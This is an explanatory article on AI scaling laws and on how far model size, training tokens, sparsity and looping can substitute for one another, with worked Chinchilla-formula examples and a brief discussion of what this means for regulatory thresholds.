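# How far model size, data, numeric precision, training time and inference compute can replace one another in AI

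## Scaling laws, and what it means for one input to replace another

A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts how well an AI model will perform from its size and the amounts of text and computation used to train it. Researchers find the formula by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. Developers use it to plan expensive training runs by forecasting their results from cheaper ones. They can also use it to estimate how much more of one input they would need to get the same result with less of another.

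### The inputs and the loss

A language model is a function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, usually a word or part of one. Its output also depends on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training changes a little at a time. N usually stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model trains on it.

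Precision is the number of bits that a model uses for each number. A model with 8 billion parameters fills 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Computation is measured in FLOPs, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute, C, is the total number of operations used to make the model. Inference compute is the number used to run the finished model.

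In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining loss is its average error at this on text it has not seen. The error on each token is the natural logarithm of one over the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08, and a model that is certain of the right token has a loss of zero. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), uses the related term perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or 8 in the one-in-eight example. He also describes prediction as equivalent to compression: the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store it.

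### Counting training compute

Training compute follows from N and D by a short count, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out. When a model processes a token, nearly every parameter multiplies some incoming number, and the product goes into a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N for the token, and it completes what is called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. The backward pass has to trace the error both to the parameters of each layer and to the numbers that came into the layer, so it costs about twice as much, 4N. The sum is 6N operations per token, and over the whole of training:

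C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² operations. Using the model requires only the forward pass, so each token it reads or writes takes about 2N operations, here 1.6 × 10¹⁰, which is a third as many as training requires per token.

The formula 6ND omits some computation, chiefly the comparison of each token with earlier tokens in its context. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because their contexts were 1,024 tokens long. By their own formula, the ratio of omitted to counted computation is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values it carries forward for each token). At a width of 4,096, the two amounts are equal when the context is about 49,000 tokens long, so 6ND can seriously underestimate the computation needed to train on long documents.

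### From small runs to a formula

Today's scaling laws for language models go back to the same 2020 paper. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in N, in D and in C, as long as the other inputs were not in short supply. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor; in their fit, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Returns diminished when they held either N or D fixed and raised the other.

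Most later work uses a slightly different form, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022 and which often goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters. It shrinks as the model grows, and α sets how fast. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls the A/N^α term the capacity or approximation error and the B/D^β term the estimation error. Researchers have to find all five constants (E, A, B, α and β) by experiment.

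To fit the formula, researchers train models across a grid of sizes and token counts and record each model's final loss on unseen text. A computer then searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. The researchers test the result on larger runs that they left out of the fit. For example, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits 221 runs from the Chinchilla work, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, and predicts the loss of larger ones with an average error of 1.34 percent for a power law and 0.79 percent for a more flexible curve.

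The accuracy of a scaling law depends heavily on how well the small models are trained. Every run has settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, and a badly chosen setting raises the loss for reasons unrelated to N or D. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. They found no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale, an imprecise law with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Poor settings raise the loss of small models more than that of large ones, so a poorly tuned study gets the slope of the curve wrong.

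### Curves of equal loss

Many pairs of N and D give the same loss. These pairs form a curve on a graph with parameters on one axis and tokens on the other, and substitution means moving along that curve. The exchange rate is how much more of one input the developer needs to stay on the curve after reducing the other. This rate can behave in three ways.

The run of 4.8 × 10²² operations above would take about 1,400 days on one chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 14 days on 100 chips, or 7 days on 200. Chips replace time at a steady rate, with each halving of the time requiring twice as many chips, at least until coordination between chips and the critical batch size (the number of tokens per training step beyond which larger steps save little time) limit the speedup.

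Parameters and tokens can replace each other, but at a worsening rate and only up to a limit. This example uses invented constants to keep the arithmetic easy: E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 2,000, and both exponents equal to one third. A target loss of 2.1 leaves 0.4 for the two shortfalls combined.

| Parameters | Loss due to model size | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.20 | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² |
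| 4 billion | 0.25 | 2.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10²² |
| 2 billion | 0.32 | 14 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 1.25 billion | 0.37 | 340 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | no amount is enough | none is enough |

Halving the model once multiplies the tokens needed by two and a half, and halving it again multiplies them by nearly six. At 1 billion parameters, the model's size alone uses up the whole allowance. The best loss that model could approach, even with unlimited text, is 2.1. In general, a 1 percent cut in parameters requires a percentage increase in tokens equal to αA/N^α divided by βB/D^β. That ratio is 1 in the first row and about 13 in the fourth.

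Sometimes more of one input cannot make up for a lack of another. If a model has a one in ten chance of solving a problem at each attempt, ten independent attempts give it a 65 percent chance of at least one success, which is useful if something can pick out the right answer. But if its chance at each attempt is zero, no number of attempts will help. Zhao similarly notes that drawing more samples does not help when they all contain the same mistake.

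### How far the fits can be trusted

The formula with separate terms for N and D is least accurate just where questions of substitution arise. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked it against two grids of 404 and 134 training runs. It did well in the middle, but its errors grew towards the corners, where a small model had seen a great deal of text or a large one very little. The reason they give is that the formula treats the two inputs as independent, whereas in their measurements raising both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They raise the sum of the two shortfall terms to a further power k:

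L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the old formula. The new formula still has a ceiling, since the loss approaches E + (A/N^α)^k with unlimited text and E + (B/D^β)^k with unlimited parameters, but the fitted constants and the predicted height of the ceiling differ. On their own grid, the average error for the largest runs, well outside the range of the fit, fell from 5.17 to 0.70 percent. On the other grid, the error at that distance fell only from 2.46 to 2.31 percent, so the new formula doesn't guarantee accurate predictions that far out either.

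Exchange rates read off a fitted curve are much less certain than the fit itself looks, because a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. In the 2020 fit, loss was proportional to training compute to the power of −0.05. With that exponent, lowering loss by 1 percent takes about 22 percent more compute, and an error of 5.17 percent in loss would put the estimate of the compute needed off by a factor of about 2.7.

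There is also no strong theory that says the curve must have this shape. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) criticizes the Chinchilla form on these grounds and gets a closer fit from ordinary regression methods that assume no formula. The constants also change with the data, the way text is split into tokens and the training method. Zhao notes that a fit can hold over several orders of magnitude and then fail when a new bottleneck appears, such as a shortage of good text. A law fitted to models of up to 6 billion parameters is therefore only a forecast for a model a hundred times larger.

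### Loss, task accuracy and general capability

The curves above hold pretraining loss constant. Someone who cares about what a model can do might instead hold constant its accuracy on a particular task or its general capability, and the rate at which one input replaces another may then differ.

With the training text fixed, loss is a good proxy for ability. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) varied model architecture, optimisation settings and other choices, and concluded that two set-ups with equal loss on the same pretraining data will have similar losses on many tasks. Only changing the pretraining data made a large difference. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited stock of text, at several model sizes, and found that all the runs fell on one curve of task score against loss. On its harder benchmarks, though, the models were too small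 to do better than chance, so the score was the error in predicting the correct answer, which is itself a kind of loss and a weaker test than counting solved problems.

Loss is less closely tied to task performance when models have different training data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that openly available models with the same validation loss can perform differently on tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different ways of splitting text into tokens also give different scores. Two developers' losses are therefore hard to compare unless they are measured on the same text and in the same unit.

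Accuracy on a single task is more erratic than loss. If a task requires twenty correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right 90 percent of the time succeeds in 12 percent of cases, and one at 99 percent succeeds in 82 percent. A modest gain per token therefore produces a large jump in task accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance followed a linear trend against loss, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 percent of cases. The rate at which one input replaces another on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

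General capability scores, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, try to average this out by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. On such scores, the largest gap between loss and capability comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Jared Kaplan, a lead author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and the later o3, had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*. Reinforcement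 learning can therefore replace pretraining when models are measured by capability, but not when they are measured by pretraining loss, which it does not affect.

### Why the exchange rate matters to rules

A limit on one input restricts what a developer can build only if other inputs replace it poorly. With the invented constants above, a cap of 4 billion parameters would hardly matter to a developer who wanted a loss of 2.1, who would need two and a half times the text and about a quarter more computation. A cap of 1 billion would make that loss unattainable. Rules for advanced AI face the same problem, but how well real inputs replace one another is less well known. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China had largely assumed that more capable systems would come from more pretraining,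 while companies were already turning to inference compute. How well a threshold on training operations or any other input holds up depends on how cheaply a developer can get the same capability from inputs it doesn't count.

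## Model size against training tokens

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for that compute. It is the natural baseline for measuring the exchange, because a larger or smaller model needs more compute to reach the same loss.

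### Three estimates of the best split

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into model size. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. By early 2022 the biggest language models had between 137 billion and 530 billion parameters, and most had been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

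In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited how to split compute between model size and training tokens. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to loss against model size and took its minimum as the best size. Third, they fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses, where L is loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and calculated the best split from the fitted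 constants. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about three times larger, trained on about three times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper to the learning rate, which is normally lowered gradually during training, reducing the loss. The 2020 paper used one schedule for all its runs and took the results of shorter runs from partway through, before the rate had dropped. This made short runs look worse than they should have. Short runs matter most at small budgets, so the best models there appeared too small, and the best model size seemed to grow too fast with compute. Later studies by Pearce and Song and by Porian and colleagues, which Videau and colleagues summarise, traced the gap to other choices in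 the 2020 paper, namely how it counted parameters and the computation in the last layer, and how it tuned the optimizer.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the new advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

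### Correcting the constants

The fitted formula's constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla, the model the formula was supposed to justify, had trained on 20, in line with the estimates from training curves and equal-compute experiments. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues explained the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) by fitting the formula again. They reconstructed 245 of the runs from a figure in the 2022 paper, reading each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour, and dropped five outliers before refitting.

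| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the loss from limited data by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. Early stopping also explains the original confidence intervals, which were so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

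The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, so the three estimates now agree. At 10²⁶ operations, however, the fit is still compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### How newer fits differ

Twenty training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but the best ratio depends on the data and the training recipe. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found a best ratio of about 4.6 in runs of 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, and attributed the difference to its data, architecture and optimizer.

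Estimates of how the best ratio of training tokens to parameters changes with compute also vary. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published values for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek got 0.45 on an early version of its training data and 0.52 on a later one. Two studies from 2025 trained ordinary transformers, the standard design for language models, on web text and got 0.46 and 0.575. At 0.46, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the best number of tokens per parameter by a factor of about 1.8, while at 0.575 it reduces that number by about two thirds. The exponent also varied with architecture in the study that got 0.46, where a recurrent design trained on web text came out at 0.55.

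Some of this variation comes from the fitting. Czech and colleagues show that the equal-compute method is biased even on noise-free data, because the loss curve isn't really a parabola, and that badly centred experiments add error. On the published runs for Meta's Llama 3, the method's estimate of the optimal token count was about 60 percent higher than that from a direct fit of the formula. Using the higher estimate at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model would waste only 6.5 percent of the compute, since the curve is nearly flat around its minimum. This flatness also means that small errors in measured loss can move the apparent optimum a long way.

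A worse problem for anyone who wants an exchange rate is that many studies train all their models at one ratio, or a few. Suppose every run has D = kN, and the two exponents are equal. The formula then becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

and the data can determine only the sum in brackets. Any division of that sum between A and B fits equally well, although each implies a different loss for a smaller model on more text. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, checked 24 published designs and found that 13 had too little variety in their ratios to separate the two terms well. They also trained about 1,900 small models, and varied designs predicted held-out losses better in 97.3 percent of comparisons. The original Chinchilla runs pass their test, with ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter.

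Even good data do not settle which formula to use. Videau and colleagues fitted both the Chinchilla formula and their coupled one, which has an extra exponent k, to 302 runs from a public collection called Farseer. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, far beyond the compute used in those runs, the best ratio was about 380 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla formula and 20 to 40 under the coupled one. When the coupled formula is fitted to Farseer, the best ratio falls as compute grows, but when it is fitted to runs that Videau and colleagues trained themselves, the ratio rises.

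### The exchange at constant loss

The exchange rate, αA/N^α divided by βB/D^β, equals one at the compute-optimal point. If it were below one, a smaller model trained on more text would reach the same loss with less compute, and if it were above one, a larger model trained on less text would.

Let s = A/N^α be the loss from limited size and t = B/D^β the loss from limited text. At the optimum αs = βt, so s = (β/α)t. Now multiply the parameters by f and the tokens by g. The loss stays the same when

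s/f^α + t/g^β = s + t

Replacing s with (β/α)t and solving for g gives

g = [1 − (β/α)(1/f^α − 1)]^(−1/β)

For a model with half the parameters, 1/f^α is 2^0.348, or 1.273. With the corrected constants, β/α is 1.052, so the square bracket is 1 − 1.052 × 0.273 = 0.713, and g = 0.713^(−2.73) = 2.52. The model therefore needs about 2.5 times the tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 2.52/2 = 1.26. With a quarter of the parameters, the bracket is 0.348, and the model needs about 18 times the tokens and 4.5 times the compute.

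The bracket reaches zero when 1/f^α = 1 + α/β = 1.951, or f = 1/6.8. No amount of training text can make up for shrinking the model to that fraction of its original size.

The equation for g does not contain E, A or B, so the ratios are the same at every scale if the starting model is compute-optimal. The large standard errors on A and B affect only the estimate of where the optimum is. Changing either exponent by one standard error keeps the limit between about 1/6.3 and 1/7.4.

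With Chinchilla's compute of 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the corrected constants put the optimum at 73 billion parameters, close to the real model's 70 billion. Every row below has the same predicted loss, 1.97:

| Size relative to the optimum | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 146 billion | 0.77 trillion | 5 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 73 billion | 1.34 trillion | 18 | 1 |
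| 1/2 | 37 billion | 3.4 trillion | 93 | 1.26 |
| 1/3 | 24 billion | 8.4 trillion | 350 | 2.1 |
| 1/4 | 18 billion | 24 trillion | 1,300 | 4.5 |
| 1/5 | 15 billion | 95 trillion | 6,500 | 14 |
| 1/6.8 | 10.7 billion | no amount is enough | – | – |

A larger model can also make up for less training data. Doubling the parameters reduces the tokens needed by 43 percent but increases compute by 15 percent. However large the model, it still needs at least a seventh of the original tokens.

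A poor split between model size and training tokens can waste a lot of compute while hardly changing the loss. The same constants predict a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, but they also imply that a compute-optimal model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

All of this assumes that every token is new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption to study training on repeated text.

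### Heavily overtrained models

Overtraining means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. Developers do it on purpose because smaller models cost less to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, as Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) note in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. That is about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss on 0.64 trillion tokens, using less than a fifth of the training compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on more text would lower its loss by at most another 0.03. These estimates are illustrative, since the constants come from a different training recipe and different text.

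Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether scaling laws still hold for overtrained models, reported in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models on three datasets, with ratios between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. At each ratio, the part of the loss above the floor E fell as a power of compute. Overtraining raised this curve but barely changed the exponent. Using small runs that totalled 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, they accurately predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute. That model's ratio of about 640 tokens per parameter is 32 times the usual 20. With the corrected constants, overtraining by this factor takes about 2.8 times the compute that a compute-optimal model needs for the same loss.

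The Chinchilla formula has done less well in newer tests. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) refitted it to five published sets of runs, then tested its predictions on the tenth of each set that used the most compute, which they had left out of the fit. The typical error in predicted loss was about 2 percent on the Chinchilla and Farseer runs and nearly 4 percent on those of Gadre and colleagues. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, a 4 percent error would be 0.08, half of what limited model size and limited training text together add to the loss.

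Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to low-compute Farseer runs and used the fits to predict high-compute runs. For overtrained models, with 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla formula was off by 1.9 percent on average and the coupled formula by 0.4 percent. Overtraining is less attractive under the coupled formula, because extra text helps a small model less than it helps a large one.

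### Fine-tuning after long training

Two models with equal pretraining loss may perform differently after further training. Most models go through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on specialised examples, such as examples of following instructions. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3 percent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on a test of instruction-following, and about 2 percent worse on science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

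The checkpoints came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in training tokens. To rule out learning rate as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens, and beyond some point this outweighed the benefit of the extra text. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Fine-tuning in smaller steps reduced the harm, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well. Quantization also changes the parameters and could do similar damage.

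The harm may depend more on how developers pretrain than on the number of tokens. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces it to lowering the learning rate, which leaves a model in a state where small changes to its parameters raise the loss steeply. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a training method designed to avoid such states delays the damage. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter period of lowering the rate also help, even when they slightly raise the pretraining loss.

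None of these studies found the effect in a large model. Springer and colleagues didn't see it in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the effect began at 2,500 in the smaller model, so larger models may not have been trained on enough text to show it. If they do show it with more training, text will be a worse substitute for parameters than the pretraining loss suggests.

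### How firm the ceiling is

The limit of one seventh is an extrapolation. The Chinchilla runs stop at 341 tokens per parameter, so even the row for a quarter of the parameters, at 1,300 tokens per parameter, is well outside their range. Videau and colleagues' own runs at Meta go up to about 2,400 tokens per parameter, but only for their smallest model, which has 134 million parameters.

The algebra above also works for their coupled formula, since two models have equal loss whenever the sums inside its bracket are equal. Applying it to the exponents they report gives quite different limits for the same runs:

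| Runs and formula | Tokens for half the parameters | Tokens for a quarter | Smallest workable size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, corrected fit | 2.5 times | 18 times | 1/6.8 |
| Meta runs, Chinchilla formula | 2.4 times | 13 times | 1/9 |
| Meta runs, coupled formula | 3.8 times | no amount is enough | 1/3 |
| Farseer runs, Chinchilla formula | 2.3 times | 9 times | 1/16 |
| Farseer runs, coupled formula | 2.5 times | 19 times | 1/6.5 |

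In every fit, halving the size of a compute-optimal model takes between 2.3 and 3.8 times the tokens to compensate, so that part of the exchange is fairly well established. For a model cut to a quarter of its size, estimates range from nine times the tokens to no amount being enough. The coupled formula predicts held-out runs better, which supports the stricter limits.

Neither formula has been properly tested at the ceiling, though. None of Videau and colleagues' runs reached the point where loss levels off, so the data can't distinguish a permanent floor from a shortfall that shrinks very slowly. On the Meta runs, the fitted floor E is 1.75 with one formula and 1.14 with the other. Bryant and Liu's formula also has a ceiling for each model size, but that ceiling, like the others, results from the form they chose for the formula. Nobody has trained a large model long enough to observe it.

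Any such ceiling also depends on the training recipe, which changes from year to year. Even if a model with 10.7 billion parameters couldn't match Chinchilla's loss with the methods of 2022, it might with later ones.

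## Stored parameters against computation per token

The models discussed so far are dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. A dense model's operations per token are about twice its parameter count, so a developer can't raise one without raising the other. Stored parameters take up memory, while operations per token determine most of the computing bill for training and use. Other designs vary the two separately. A mixture-of-experts model stores many parameters and uses a few of them on each token, whereas a looped model stores few and uses them several times per token.

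### How a mixture-of-experts model works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which works on the token alone and holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with several, called experts. A small router multiplies the token's current list of values by a learned matrix to give each expert a score. The layer then runs only the few experts with the highest scores, which can differ from token to token. Training adjusts the router and experts together, usually with a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same few experts.

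*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) uses a design in which each layer has 4d² parameters for attention and 9d² for each expert, where d is the model's width. A layer with 32 experts stores 4d² + 32 × 9d² = 292d² parameters. Only one expert runs for each token, so a token uses 4d² + 9d² = 13d² parameters, or 4.5 percent of those stored. Training compute depends on these active parameters, so they replace N in 6ND.

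### How many experts to leave idle

Sparsity is the share of experts that a token doesn't use. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models with sparsities from 0 to 98 percent on budgets of 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations. For each budget, they fitted a function that predicts loss from stored parameters and sparsity. With no limit on stored parameters, loss kept falling as sparsity rose, up to the sparsest models. The best sparse models stored more parameters than the best dense ones but used fewer per token, so they could train on more text with the same compute.

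With the number of stored parameters fixed, sparsity helped only up to a point. For models with up to about 500 million parameters, a dense design was best for most training compute budgets. The best level of sparsity rose with the number of stored parameters and fell with training compute. A small model with a large budget has already been trained on a lot of text, so it gains more from using all its parameters on each token than from training on still more text.

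Ludziejewski and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. They trained over 280 models with 1 to 32 experts, up to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 5 billion stored ones, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula whose constants change with the number of experts. Their predictions for the best number of experts depend on the memory available for running the model:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB (one consumer graphics card) | 80 GB (one data-centre chip) | 640 GB (a server with eight such chips) |
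|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Sparse models can outperform dense models without using more memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained three kinds of model with 1.1 billion stored parameters each. Over a range of equal budgets, the versions with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one and needed 36 and 61 percent fewer operations per token, respectively.

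Newer studies reached similar conclusions. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found, in 446 experiments at Tencent, that the best share of active parameters shrinks as the stored total grows. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that higher sparsity lowered the achievable loss at each of five budgets. But these optima count only operations and, as Abnar and colleagues acknowledge, leave out memory use and data movement between chips, which can grow with sparsity.

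Extra experts also bring diminishing returns. Ludziejewski and colleagues' formula caps the benefit at the equivalent of about 290 experts, however many the model has. Like the ceilings on overtraining, this cap comes from the form of the equation rather than from measurements, since the experiments used at most 32 experts.

### Equal compute, ten times the parameters

The rows below use their fitted constants to compare dense and 32-expert models. The first two are the best dense model and the best 32-expert model for 10²¹ operations. The third is the 32-expert model that reaches the dense model's loss with the fewest operations.

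| Model | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 29 billion | 10²¹ | 2.35 |
| 32 experts, same compute | 59 billion | 2.85 billion | 58 billion | 10²¹ | 2.25 |
| 32 experts, same loss | 28 billion | 1.4 billion | 39 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.35 |

With the same training compute as a dense model, the 32-expert model stores ten times as many parameters, uses half as many on each token and trains on twice as much text. To match its loss, a dense model would need about three times the training compute and four times the operations per token, but would store only a fifth as many parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the model in the third row takes up 56 gigabytes of memory and the dense model with equal loss takes up 11.

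These figures are extrapolations, since the largest 32-expert model in the experiments stored 5 billion parameters and used 321 million per token. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the factor of three is less certain.

A parameter count can be misleading in any law that uses one. In this example, putting the second model's 59 billion stored parameters into 6ND would overstate its training compute about twentyfold.

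### Looped models

A looped model feeds the output of some of its layers back into the same layers. Typically, a token goes once through a few opening layers, several times through a middle block and once through a few closing layers. If the model has N parameters, M of them in the middle block, then running the block R times takes as much compute per token as running an unlooped model with N + (R − 1)M parameters. The formula 6ND underestimates the training compute of a looped model because it counts the block only once.

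Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. At its maximum of 50 passes, it uses as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), though it doesn't necessarily perform as well as one. More passes greatly improved its results on reasoning tests, but Geiping and colleagues call the model a proof of concept. Looping also slows the model down because each pass has to wait for the one before. Standard software also keeps separate working memory for every pass.

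The Ouro models of Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run each token through the same layers four times. After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, they matched plain models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. This saves a lot of memory but little computation, because four passes through 2.6 billion parameters require about as much computation as one pass through 10 billion.

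Whether the extra computation is well spent depends on what else it could have bought. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight passes. They kept the number of layer computations per token constant, so models with more passes had fewer stored parameters. They then replaced N in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of parameters:

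N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_loop

Here N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_loop is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, a repeated pass would be worth as much as a new block of parameters, and if φ were 0, it would be worth nothing. The measured value of φ is 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block four times is therefore worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters performs like a plain one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as a plain one with 1 billion.

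A richer connection between passes raised the exponent φ to 0.65, while a common shortcut that traces errors back through only the later passes lowered it to 0.38.

*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) fits the benefit of looping with a curve that levels off, whereas a power law lets the benefit grow without limit. For dense models with 16 passes, twice as many as in the runs used for the fit, the curve's typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the power law. In the final fit, extra passes through a dense block are never worth more than 0.37 of a new block. With eight experts per layer, the limit is roughly 0.7, perhaps because a token can visit different experts on each pass.

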